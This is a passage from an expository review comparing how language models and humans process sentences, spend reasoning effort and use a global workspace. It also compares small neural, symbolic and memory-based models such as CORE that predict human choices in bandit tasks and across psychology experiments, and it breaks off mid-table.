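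Fodor and colleagues claim that language models don't combine information about who did what to whom with the meanings of the words into a single representation of the sentence, as the brain seems to. They do not conclude that the models miss the difference between the two sentences. When asked to rate the similarity of the pairs directly, GPT-4 gave ratings that correlated with people's at 0.838, better than any model in the table. The role model also relies on GPT-4 to identify who did what to whom.

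On the same 918 pairs, people's own ratings of similarity had almost no correlation with brain activity, so the brain measure doesn't track similarity of meaning as people judge it. A model could therefore match this measure poorly and still represent sentences much as people understand them.

The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста* reports evidence that language models bind words to roles internally. Researchers from Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft wrote a formula that encodes each word together with its role, then substituted the formula's vectors for the model's own. With these vectors, OpenAI's GPT-OSS solved problems in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar almost as well as before. The researchers could also edit the roles. When the model was given "the spy helped the smart poet", they moved "smart" to the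 spy, and the model behaved as if it had read "the smart spy helped the poet". Such edits worked about 90 per cent of the time. Because the edits change what the model does, they are better evidence about its steps than a correlation with a brain scan. The researchers think the brain may do something similar but say studies of brain activity would be needed to find out.

### Longer reasoning on harder problems

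Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues compared the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers, a measure of its effort, with the time people take to solve the same problems. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, they report that a model writes more tokens on the problems that take people longer, both among problems of the same kind and across kinds of problem. According to MIT News, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models. Puzzles in which one has to infer how a coloured grid changes and apply the change to a new grid took the most. Developers had not aimed for this similarity. Fedorenko says in Michalowski's *The cost of thinking* (2025) that they want correct responses and don't care whether the models work as humans do.

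Other researchers have found the same pattern in other tasks. One is abductive reasoning, in which people choose the most plausible of several explanations. Longer questions take longer to read, which could produce a correlation by itself, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) still found one after removing the effect of length from both measures. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar pattern for dilemmas about which online posts to remove.

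The correlation has exceptions. In tasks with made-up words, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more tokens on the items that took people longer, but that reasoning models in general did not. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same item. Models used more tokens when they got it wrong, while people took less time, which suggests that people give up and models keep going. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied two models' reasoning budgets and found that this didn't change how closely their effort followed people's.

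Pylyshyn's test for strong equivalence requires the effort of both systems to vary with the input in the same way, and these studies come closer to applying it than most. But effort can correlate strongly between quite different procedures. To sort 4, 8 and 16 cards that start in reverse order, insertion sort makes 6, 28 and 120 comparisons and merge sort makes 4, 12 and 32, a correlation of 0.995. Both need more steps for more cards, just as almost any way of solving a hard puzzle takes longer than almost any way of adding two numbers. Telling the procedures apart requires inputs that are hard for one and easy for the other, such as cards in reverse order compared with cards already sorted. The behaviour on wrong answers may be an example.

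The steps a model writes out also may not be the ones that lead to its answer. De Varda and colleagues accept this in a reply to a critic, cited in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. They argue that reasoning text can account for how much effort human thinking takes without being a faithful record of how the model reasons. Their argument defends using the text's length to predict human effort, but leaves open whether its content matches human thought.

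### A workspace for reportable thoughts

People cannot report most of the processing in their brains. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that all of them can access. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which argues that language models have developed something that plays a similar role.

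The researchers looked for information in the network that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector at the last layer for that token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ shifts $h_{\text{final},t'}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and a thousand texts. With $J_\ell$, the researchers can translate any vector inside the network into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

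When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted. But the lists of words for its intermediate layers included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Only a few such words are strongly active at a time, and most of what the network represents is outside this set.

When the researchers then suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down. This resembles the human division between deliberate thought and automatic processing. The result is stronger evidence than a good fit to brain data because it comes from an intervention. The same representations also changed when the model was told to hold something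 in mind, and the model could use them for different tasks.

The researchers selected these representations because the model could report them, so they still had to test whether the same representations also served reasoning and the other functions. They acknowledge that the mechanism is only partly like the brain's. In the brain, the workspace sends information back to the specialised processes through loops, while a language model's layers pass it in one direction for each token. The model has no clearly separate processes for different kinds of input, and it is unclear whether it has anything like the sudden "ignition" that marks the entry of information into the brain's workspace. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

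Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, examined the claim in an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey before publication, and Anthropic's team ran some of its experiments partly in response.

### Do language models mainly emulate people?

The answer depends on how finely one describes the steps. "Find the state, then name its capital" describes both Claude and a person who knows some geography, and so does "keep a few things in mind and reason with them". At this level, language models share some organisation with people, and interventions show that they use it. Strong equivalence requires a match at a finer level, where, in the case of addition, models and people share only the memorised table of single-digit sums.

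The claim that language models work "mainly" as people do is also about proportions. To support it, researchers would need to trace a representative sample of tasks and find that most of the model's steps match human ones. They have traced only selected cases in a few models, so the claim is unproven. If people add by the school method, the addition circuit shows that the model's steps differ from human ones in at least one simple task. The traced cases are also too few to show that models work in a wholly alien way.

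Better tools for tracing models will solve only half the problem, because we also need to trace how people think. When a model adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues can identify which feature supplied the 5 in 95 and change it to see what happens. Nobody can yet do the same for a person, so for most tasks the human procedure we would compare the model with is itself a hypothesis.

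## How small a model can predict a person's choices in a single task?

Centaur uses 70 billion parameters to predict choices in many kinds of experiment. A model of a single task can be far smaller. Psychologists have built dozens of models for bandit tasks, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the two-armed version, a person or animal repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two levers, and each choice brings a reward or nothing. One option is usually rewarded more often than the other, but the odds change over time, so the player has to keep learning.

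### The classical model

The standard model, Q-learning, stores a value for each option, which is a running estimate of the reward it brings. Suppose that on trial $t$ the player chooses option $a$ and receives reward $r_t$. The model then updates the value of that option:

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = Q_t(a) + \alpha\,[r_t - Q_t(a)].$$

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward and what the model expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the value moves in response. The value of the other option stays the same. A second formula turns the two values into a probability of choosing left:

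$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q_\text{left}-Q_\text{right})}}.$$

If $\beta$ is large, the model nearly always picks the option with the higher value, and if $\beta$ is 0, it picks at random.

In this example, the learning rate is 0.3, $\beta$ is 3, and the values of both options start at 0.5. A reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0.

| Trial | Choice and outcome | Prediction error | Value of left | Value of right | Probability of left on the next trial |
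|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, reward | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.611 |
| 2 | Left, nothing | −0.65 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.466 |
| 3 | Right, reward | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.65 | 0.358 |

The model gave the player's three choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.611 and 0.534, so its average negative log-likelihood is 0.605, compared with 0.693 for blind guessing.

The size of such a model can mean its number of parameters or its number of variables, and it has two of each. The parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, stay fixed for a given player, while the variables, which are the values of the options, change from trial to trial and are the model's only record of the past.

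### Networks with one to four units

Researchers who use a classical model have to choose the update rule themselves. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) let small networks learn the rule from the choices of individual animals and people. After each trial, a recurrent network receives the choice and its outcome, updates the unit values carried over from the previous trial, and gives a probability for each option. Each unit is therefore one variable, like the value of an option in Q-learning.

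The networks consist of gated units, which update roughly as follows:

$$h_\text{new} = (1-w)\,h_\text{old} + w\,u.$$

Here $u$ is a target and $w$ determines how far the unit moves towards it. Q-learning is the special case in which $w$ is the learning rate and $u$ is the reward. In the network, $w$ and $u$ can depend on the latest choice and reward and on the current values of all the units, so the learning rate can vary between situations.

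Li and colleagues tested the networks on six tasks. Some have two stages. The first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and the chance of a reward depends on the place. The table shows five of the eight data sets.

| Task | Participants | Units in the best-predicting networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, odds that swap | 2 monkeys | 2 |
| Two-stage task | 4 rats | 2 |
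| Two-stage task with changing routes | 17 mice | 4 |
| Three options, odds that swap | 1,010 people | 5–20 |
| Four options, drifting rewards | 918 people | 5–20 |

In the sixth task, a more complex one with two stages that 1,961 people did, the best networks also had between 5 and 20 units. Across the human tasks, networks with two to four units predicted choices less well than the best networks, but still better than any classical model with the same number of variables. In the animal tasks, every network beat all the classical models with as many variables as it had units, and larger networks did not predict choices significantly better.

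The networks and the classical models are matched only in their number of variables. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. The extra parameters allow a more complicated update rule, and Li and colleagues attribute the networks' advantage to this flexibility. The advantage did not come from memorising the data, because they tested the models on trials held out of training. They also fitted networks to choices simulated with known classical models. The best network had as many units as the true model had variables, and predicted the choices about as well as that model did.

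The networks are more flexible than the classical models, so they need more data. When trained on one individual alone, they needed 500 to 3,000 trials to beat the classical models, and most human participants had done only 150 to 200. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's choices, then trained a tiny "student" network for each person to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for that person. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

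Even so, the networks are tiny compared with language models. At 16 bits each, 80 parameters take up 1,280 bits, about a billionth of what Centaur's base model needs. Li and colleagues compared the tiny networks with larger recurrent networks trained on the same tasks, not with language models such as Centaur, though UC San Diego's *How Do We Reach Decisions?* reports that they predict as well as larger networks "such as those powering commercial AI applications".

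### Reading a strategy from a plot

If a network has only one unit, a single number describes its state. In a task with two options, this can be the logarithm of the odds of choosing left:

$$L = \ln\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

When $L$ is 0, the player is equally likely to choose either option, and when it is 2, the player chooses left 88 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues plot the change in $L$ after a trial against its value before the trial, with one curve for each of the four combinations of choice and outcome. Where a curve crosses zero, $L$ stops changing, so the preference would settle there if the same choice and outcome kept recurring.

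The plots show differences between strategies that may lead to similar choices. In a one-variable version of Q-learning, repeated failures make the player indifferent between the options. A player who infers from the rules which option is currently better treats a failure on the left like a success on the right, and so comes to prefer the right. The network fitted to one of the monkeys behaved more like Q-learning. Failures moved it towards indifference, and unexpected rewards changed its preference greatly.

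But some of its curves bent in ways that none of the classical models predicted. The monkey's learning rate and its tendency to repeat a choice regardless of reward both depended on how strong its preference already was. Rewards also had a stronger effect for one option than for the other.

For networks with two units, the plot has one unit on each axis, and arrows show how each kind of trial changes the state. In a network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded option moved towards that of the other option rather than towards zero. Suppose the left option has a value of 0.2 and the right 0.6, and the monkey chooses left without reward. With a learning rate of 0.3, Q-learning lowers the value of left to 0.14. If the value instead moves 30 per cent of the way towards 0.6, it rises to 0.32, and the monkey becomes more willing to try left again. When Li and colleagues added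 this rule to the classical model, it predicted the choices nearly as well as the two-unit network.

Another new pattern appeared in rats and mice doing two-stage tasks. Suppose a rat chooses left, which usually leads to place A, but ends up in place B and finds a reward. A rat that used the layout of the task would then favour the right, which usually leads to B, while one that repeated rewarded choices would favour the left. In several animals, the reward instead made the two choices more equally likely. Animals that showed this pattern more strongly tended to do better at the task (a correlation of 0.62).

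Plots become impractical for networks with more units, so Li and colleagues summarised each network fitted to people's choices with a linear formula. In the task with four options, for example, they found that a reward sometimes lowered the value of the options the person had not chosen. Adding these patterns to the classical models improved those models' predictions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements over existing models were modest. Still, they used the networks to find rules that researchers had missed in tasks studied for years.

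### Penalising information and searching for programs

Instead of fixing the number of units in advance, researchers can charge a network for the information it carries. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, gave a network five variables, each with its own update rule. Before a variable passes to the next trial, the network adds random noise to it. Training minimises

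$$\text{prediction score} + \lambda \times \text{information penalty}.$$

The penalty is zero if a variable carries only noise, and it rises as the variable carries more information about the past. The network therefore keeps a variable only if the variable improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Similar penalties apply to the information that each update rule uses.

Miller and colleagues first tested this on choices generated by Q-learning. The trained network kept two of its five variables. Each closely followed the value of one option and changed only when the player chose that option. On data from 20 rats, a network with a small penalty slightly outperformed the best model researchers had built by hand. For one rat, the network used one variable when the penalty was high, two when it was lower and three when it was lower still. The number of variables needed to model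 a rat therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the researcher will give up.

Another option is to search for short computer programs that predict the choices. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to write candidate programs, scored them on recorded choices, and had the language model vary and combine the most successful ones. The resulting programs run without the language model, and they predicted behaviour better than the best existing models for each of three species, including people.

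A program selected only for predictive accuracy can grow long. The system in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* therefore also rewards simplicity. The one in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) regularly removes unneeded parameters. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares programs fitted to people's and language models' play in a strategic game, and analyses the simplest of those that fit well.

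None of these methods guarantees that people or animals use the procedure it finds. Miller and colleagues describe their networks as a source of hypotheses that still need testing, and *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* describes its programs the same way. Program search also inherits biases from the language model's training data, as *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) points out. If that data includes papers on Q-learning, the model may keep proposing variations of it, so finding familiar ideas in the best program is weaker evidence for those ideas than it seems.

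### People remember more than a running value

Q-learning compresses everything that has happened with an option into one number. If people do the same, a better formula for updating that number should improve the model's predictions without additional memory. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* with 862 people, who made more than 600,000 choices among four options. Each option gave between 1 and 100 points, and the amounts drifted over time.

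Eckstein, who also worked on the penalised networks and the program search, started with the best of many versions of Q-learning. This version had six parameters and included forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. The researchers then replaced its formulas with neural networks and gradually gave the networks more information. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly for people whose data were not used in training. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

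| Information used to update the chosen option | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Reward and old value, with the classical formula | 60.6% |
| Reward and old value, with any formula | 60.8% |
| Reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Reward and a flexible memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
| Anything from earlier trials (general network) | 68.3% |

Letting the network learn any formula made no significant difference, and the formula it learned was close to the classical one. The classical model lacked memory. With a flexible memory of earlier rewards and a separate one of earlier choices, the model predicted as well as a general recurrent network. The memory changes how the model responds to the next reward rather than determining the choice directly. Part of it tracks the last few rewards, and part reflects the whole history of the task.

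One running value per option is not enough to capture how people respond to the order of rewards. Suppose an option starts with a value of 50 and the learning rate is 0.3. Its value is 59.3 after rewards of 80 and then 60, but 50.9 after rewards of 40 and then 60. Q-learning is therefore more likely to choose the option again after the falling rewards. People were more likely to choose it again after the rising rewards, as if they expected the rise to continue. They also tended to stay with one option for long stretches, then try all four in turn. Of the models Eckstein and colleagues examined in detail, only those with information about the other options or a flexible memory reproduced the preference for rising rewards, and only the flexible memory came close to reproducing people's sequences of choices.

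Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everyone, so the flexible memory may partly have helped by picking up differences between people from their earlier choices. Their additional analyses indicate that this may contribute to the main result but cannot explain it. The result is compatible with another study, in which networks with 5 to 20 units best predicted people's choices in a similar four-option task. Both studies suggest that predicting people's choices in a bandit task takes more than a few running values, but neither suggests that it takes anything like a language model.

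The more successful model is also simple in some ways. It uses the same rule for all four options, processes rewards and choices separately, and then adds the results. Removing any of these restrictions did not improve its predictions. People's choices in this task therefore seem to depend on a rich memory within a fairly simple structure.

### How much of the rest is random?

Even the best of these models gets nearly a third of the choices wrong. Some errors may come from patterns that no model has found yet, and others from randomness in the choices themselves. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied part of this variation using the horizon task, which other researchers had also run with Centaur. People's first free choice in this task varies more when they have six free choices than when they have one. Psychologists call this random exploration, but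 the choices might only look random because the classical model is too simple to predict them.

Luo and colleagues combined data from 1,392 people and compared the classical model with seven kinds of neural network. They measured fit by how much of the score for blind guessing a model removes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{model's score}}{\ln 2}.$$

The classical model scored 0.543, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.22, while the networks' $R^2$ values ranged from 0.31 to 0.39. The networks therefore captured patterns that the classical model treats as noise. If the extra variability in the first of six free choices also consisted of such patterns, the networks should have predicted the first free choice almost equally well in both conditions.

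Networks that were given each participant's identity correctly predicted the first free choice 82 per cent of the time in games with one free choice, and 76 per cent of the time in games with six. The classical model, fitted to each person separately, was also about 6 percentage points less accurate in the longer games. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at each participant's first game, and when they gave the networks information from earlier games. Within the longer games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained.

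This is good evidence that much of the extra variability is random, at least relative to what the experiment recorded. It is not proof, because a choice may depend on a passing thought that the experiment did not record. It also does not show how much of people's behaviour is noise overall. The networks also mispredicted 18 per cent of choices when people had only one to make, and the study was not designed to separate randomness from undiscovered patterns in those errors.

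### What a narrow task can reveal

Li and colleagues estimate the complexity of behaviour by its dimensionality, the smallest number of variables about the past needed to predict future behaviour as well as possible. This number depends on the task as well as the player. If an experiment always rewarded the left lever and never the right, anyone who had learned this and wanted the reward would keep pressing left. A model with no variables would predict their choices perfectly, and it would work equally well for a rat and for a person who was thinking about something else.

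Real bandit tasks are less extreme, but they still allow only a few responses and give little information per trial. Li and colleagues say the low dimensionality they found in animals is to be expected in tasks this simple. They attribute the higher dimensionality they found in people partly to more complex tasks and partly to richer human thinking. Their data cannot separate these causes, because the people and the animals did different tasks.

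When a small model predicts people's choices well in one task, we can conclude that their behaviour in that task is fairly simple, but not that their minds are. The model also leaves out much of what a participant does. Researchers choose the model for each experiment and specify what counts as a choice and a reward. A person in an unfamiliar experiment has to work this out from the instructions, and can then go on to do a different experiment.

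## Can one small model predict behaviour across many experiments?

A model of many experiments has to infer from the text of each session what the choices and rewards are. Researchers have tried to make such a model small either by fine-tuning a smaller language model than Centaur's or by training a small network from scratch on records of experiments alone.

### Shrinking the language model

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen base models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101, the collection that Centaur learned from. Some of the older models can process only a few thousand tokens at a time, so they miss up to 40 per cent of the trials. The main comparisons therefore use the eight models that can process almost all of them, five from the Qwen3 family and three from Llama 3.

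Model size made little difference to how well the fine-tuned models predicted held-out participants. Fine-tuning improved the eight models' scores by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters improved the fine-tuned Qwen3 models' scores by only 0.019. Larger models predicted people better before fine-tuning, but smaller ones gained more from it and almost caught up.

Oh and Gobet also varied the rank of the adapters, the small sets of parameters that are added to a model and trained during fine-tuning. A rank-64 adapter has sixteen times as many parameters as a rank-4 adapter. The table shows how large a model had to be to match Centaur, which scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet ran it on their own system.

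| Adapter rank | Model size needed to match Centaur |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion parameters |
| 8 (Centaur's own rank) | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or 64 | 0.6 billion |

A small model with a large adapter can do as well as a large model with a small one. With a rank-64 adapter, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.513, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-4 adapter.

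The exact sizes in the table are uncertain because Centaur did slightly worse on Oh and Gobet's system than in its published results. The average difference over 46 experiments was 0.024, though the median was only 0.006. This difference could change which small model counts as matching Centaur, but it does not affect the finding that model size matters little, which comes from comparing the new models with each other.

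More participants would not have helped much either. Oh and Gobet trained the models on a sixteenth of the data, then doubled the amount four times until they were using all of it. The doublings improved the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Even the smallest portion included all 160 experiments, so these figures do not show how much a greater variety of experiments would help.

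The type of data mattered more. Language models fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason predicted people's behaviour no better than their base models. Socrates, a model fine-tuned on 2.9 million responses from social science experiments, did worse than its base model on several tasks. Socrates had learned to predict how answers are distributed across a population, whereas predicting the choices in Psych-101 requires following one person through a session.

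### Why size matters more in new experiments

Oh and Gobet then tested the models on eighteen experiments from Psych-201 that are not in Psych-101. The eight models' scores had differed by at most 0.028 on held-out participants, but differed by up to 0.244 on the new experiments. A tenfold increase in size improved the fine-tuned Qwen3 models' scores by 0.014 on held-out participants and 0.104 on the new experiments, and the Llama models' scores by 0.026 and 0.172.

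This is probably because the two tests require different abilities. In a familiar experiment, the model has been trained on records of many other people doing the same task, described in the same words. It can learn what people tend to do next without relying much on the instructions. In a new experiment, it has to infer from the text how the task works, and larger base models are better at this.

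Results for different kinds of experiment support this explanation. The next table covers the fifteen new experiments in which people chose from a fixed number of options, $k$. It shows the fraction by which each model lowers the score from that of blind guessing, $\ln k$. Luo and colleagues used the same measure for the horizon task.

| New experiments | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | Centaur, 70 billion |
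|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage tasks (2) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Slot-machine tasks (4) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Other decisions (2) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Language, attention and arithmetic (7) | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Model size made the most difference in the last group, which differs most from the bulk of Psych-101. In one experiment on what speakers imply, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 1.25 and the largest 0.77, compared with 1.39 for blind guessing. In a new slot-machine experiment, the same two models scored 0.28 and 0.26, compared with 0.69 for blind guessing. Psych-101 contains many slot-machine tasks, so the smallest model could transfer what it had learned from them.

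The results depend on more than the base model's size. The fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models both have 8 billion parameters, but on the eighteen new experiments the Qwen3 model averaged 0.80 and the Llama model 0.88. Centaur averaged 0.82, even though it is almost nine times as large.

Oh and Gobet suspect that the models score similarly on familiar experiments because their scores are near the noise ceiling. But they acknowledge that Psych-101 may contain patterns that this kind of fine-tuning cannot extract, in which case a different method could do better.

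### CORE, a model built from memories

Even the smallest of these models starts from a base model trained on a large amount of ordinary text. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE ("contextual retrieval and encoding"), a model trained only on records of experiments. CORE has 452,608 parameters, and Centaur has about 155,000 times as many. The study is a preprint from October 2026, and no independent team has yet published a check of its results.

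Binz and Schulz also worked on Centaur. In the grant proposal *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, Binz calls Centaur a black box that predicts well but gives limited insight into how people think. CORE is an attempt to combine Centaur's breadth with principles that psychologists already use, such as learning from prediction errors.

The data come from the 137 experiments in Psych-201, across 62 studies, in which people responded by pressing buttons. Binz and Schulz used one language model to rewrite the transcripts and another to check them. CORE learned from 7,036,442 choices made in 80,452 sessions. These button presses make up less than a third of the responses in Psych-201. The transcripts also include typed words and numerical answers, but CORE does not predict them.

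Software first converts each transcript into phonemes, the sounds that make up spoken words. CORE learns a vector of 128 numbers for each phoneme during training. The vectors pass through six memory layers. Each layer looks up something in its memory, adds the result to its input and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, a formula turns the vector into a probability for each button.

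CORE's memories are empty at the start of every session, so all its information about a participant comes from that session's transcript. The parameters are the same for everyone and determine what the memories store, how fast they lose it and what they return.

### How a memory layer works

At each step $t$, a memory receives an input vector $x_t$ and calculates four things from it. The key $k_t$ works like a label under which to store information, and the query $q_t$ like a label to look up. The learning rates $\beta_t$ determine how strongly to store the new information. The forgetting factors $\alpha_t$ determine how much of the old information to keep, so a factor of 0.9 keeps 90 per cent. The memory itself is a matrix, $H$, and three formulas describe what happens to it:

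$$v_t = x_t - H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)\,k_t$$

$$H_t = H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

$$y_t = H_t q_t$$

The first formula calculates a prediction error $v_t$, the difference between the input and what the memory holds under that key. The second weakens the old contents and stores the error. The third retrieves $y_t$, the information that matches the query. The notation $\mathrm{diag}$ means that each number in $\alpha_t$ or $\beta_t$ multiplies one column or one row of the matrix.

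For example, suppose someone is playing two slot machines and each vector has two numbers. The first number in the input is 1 if they chose the left machine and −1 if they chose the right. The second is 1 if the machine paid out and 0 if it did not. The key is (1, 0) for the left machine and (0, 1) for the right. All forgetting factors are 0.9 and all learning rates are 0.5.

On the first trial, the left machine pays, so the input is (1, 1). The memory is empty and predicts (0, 0), which makes the error (1, 1). Half of the error goes into the left-hand column, which belongs to the left machine:

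$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the second trial, the left machine pays nothing, and the input is (1, 0). Forgetting first reduces each 0.5 to 0.45. The memory therefore predicts (0.45, 0.45), and the error is (0.55, −0.45). Adding half of this to the left-hand column gives

$$H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.725 & 0 \\ 0.225 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the third trial, the right machine pays, and the input is (−1, 1). Forgetting reduces the left-hand column again. The memory holds nothing for the right machine yet, so the whole input is an error, and half of it goes into the right-hand column:

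$$H_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6525 & -0.5 \\ 0.2025 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row now holds an estimate of each machine's payout. The query (1, 0) retrieves 0.2025 for the left-hand machine, and (0, 1) retrieves 0.5 for the right-hand one. Later layers can use the difference to raise the predicted probability that the person will choose the right-hand machine. A query between the two keys, such as (0.6, 0.8), retrieves a mixture of the two estimates, 0.6 × 0.2025 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.52. So what the memory has stored about one option can affect predictions about similar ones.

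Without forgetting, the bottom row would follow the Q-learning formula exactly, with a learning rate of 0.5 and starting values of 0. CORE's memory is more flexible than Q-learning because its learning rates and forgetting factors depend on the input. It can also store any information in the vectors, not only rewards.

The example is simpler than CORE, where a step is a single phoneme rather than a whole trial and the memories are much larger. Each layer has four memories, each a matrix of 32 by 32 numbers. Although CORE has few parameters, it keeps a large record of the session. Across all its layers, it carries 24,576 numbers from one step to the next, compared with two for Q-learning in a task with two options.

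The example also describes a later layer, because the first layer cannot link a machine to its payout. In the first layer, the input is the vector for one phoneme, and the key comes from that same phoneme. Each layer adds what it retrieves from earlier text to its input, so later layers can receive vectors that contain both the machine and its payout.

### Predicting choices in held-out sessions

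Binz and Schulz set aside up to 10 per cent of each study's sessions, and no more than 100, for testing. This gave them 2,900 test sessions with 597,873 choices. They compared CORE with Centaur and with a small Transformer, the type of network used in most language models. The Transformer had as many layers as CORE and vectors of the same length, and was trained on the same sessions as CORE. The totals below are sums of negative log-likelihoods over all the test choices.

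| Model | Total score | Average per choice | Average probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.439 | 0.64 |
| Transformer | 329,043 | 0.550 | 0.58 |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.651 | 0.52 |

CORE predicted choices better than the Transformer in all 62 studies and better than Centaur in 47. It also showed little sign of having memorised its training data, on which it averaged 0.436 per choice.

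The Transformer processed ordinary language-model tokens instead of phonemes, which might have put it at a disadvantage. Binz and Schulz therefore also trained a version of CORE on ordinary tokens. This version scored 269,586, still far better than the Transformer, so the phonemes account for only about a tenth of CORE's lead.

The rest of CORE's lead may not come from psychology. Its rule for storing prediction errors closely resembles the one in Gated Delta Networks, a design that machine-learning researchers already use in language models. Binz and Schulz acknowledge the similarity and say that CORE differs because its only computation is writing to memory and reading from it. They do not compare its predictions with those of a Gated Delta Network. They also gave the Transformer the same dimensions as CORE and do not report looking for settings that suit the Transformer better.

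### Charging a model for its flexibility

Binz and Schulz also compared CORE and the Transformer in a second way, which penalises unnecessary flexibility. The marginal likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the data when one averages over all possible values of its parameters, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand:

$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

Here $D$ is the data and $w$ the parameters. Suppose someone makes ten choices and picks left seven times. One model has no adjustable parameters and gives left a probability of 0.5 every time, so the probability of the sequence is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00098. Another model has one parameter, the probability of left, which can be anything from 0 to 1. At the parameter's best value, 0.7, the sequence has a probability of 0.0022, but averaged over all values, the probability is only 0.00076, because most values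 fit badly. The simpler model therefore has the higher marginal likelihood, although the other fits better when its parameter is tuned.

CORE also did better on negative log marginal likelihood, where lower is better, scoring 3,498,133 to the Transformer's 4,592,031. Both figures are approximations, because nobody can average over every setting of hundreds of thousands of parameters. Binz and Schulz estimated them from how sharply the fit worsens as each parameter moves away from its trained value. They gave no figure for Centaur because it is unclear how to count what it learned from ordinary text.

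### Is the comparison with Centaur fair?

CORE's lead over Centaur is the most striking result, since Centaur is so much larger, but the two models learned from different data. CORE learned from other sessions of the same 62 studies, in the same newly written transcripts. Centaur learned from Psych-101, which lacks some of the studies and has different wording for the others, and Binz and Schulz do not report fine-tuning it again on the new data.

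Oh and Gobet used at least seven of the 62 studies as new experiments because Psych-101 does not include them. For these studies, CORE had to predict how new people would behave in a task that was in its training data, while Centaur had to predict behaviour in a task that was not in its training data.

The new wording may also have made Centaur less accurate. In Oh and Gobet's tests, which used other transcripts, Centaur averaged 0.43 on those seven studies, much better than its average of 0.651 across Binz and Schulz's whole comparison. The averages are not directly comparable, because all seven studies offer two options at a time and some of the others offer more. Still, Centaur may predict these choices better than the comparison indicates. Other researchers can check this against the scores Binz and Schulz have published for each study.

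If the test sessions from older studies were not the ones that Centaur's creators had held out, Centaur may have been trained on data from many of the same people, which could have given it an advantage.

The comparison therefore shows that CORE predicts these choices better than the released version of Centaur, but not that a model with half a million parameters would beat a large language model fine-tuned on the same transcripts. A first test of this would take little compute, since Oh and Gobet fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Psych-101 in four hours on one graphics processor.

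### What each part of CORE contributes

To find out which of CORE's features matter, Binz and Schulz removed or replaced them one at a time and retrained the model each time. The table gives the average score per choice on the held-out sessions.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
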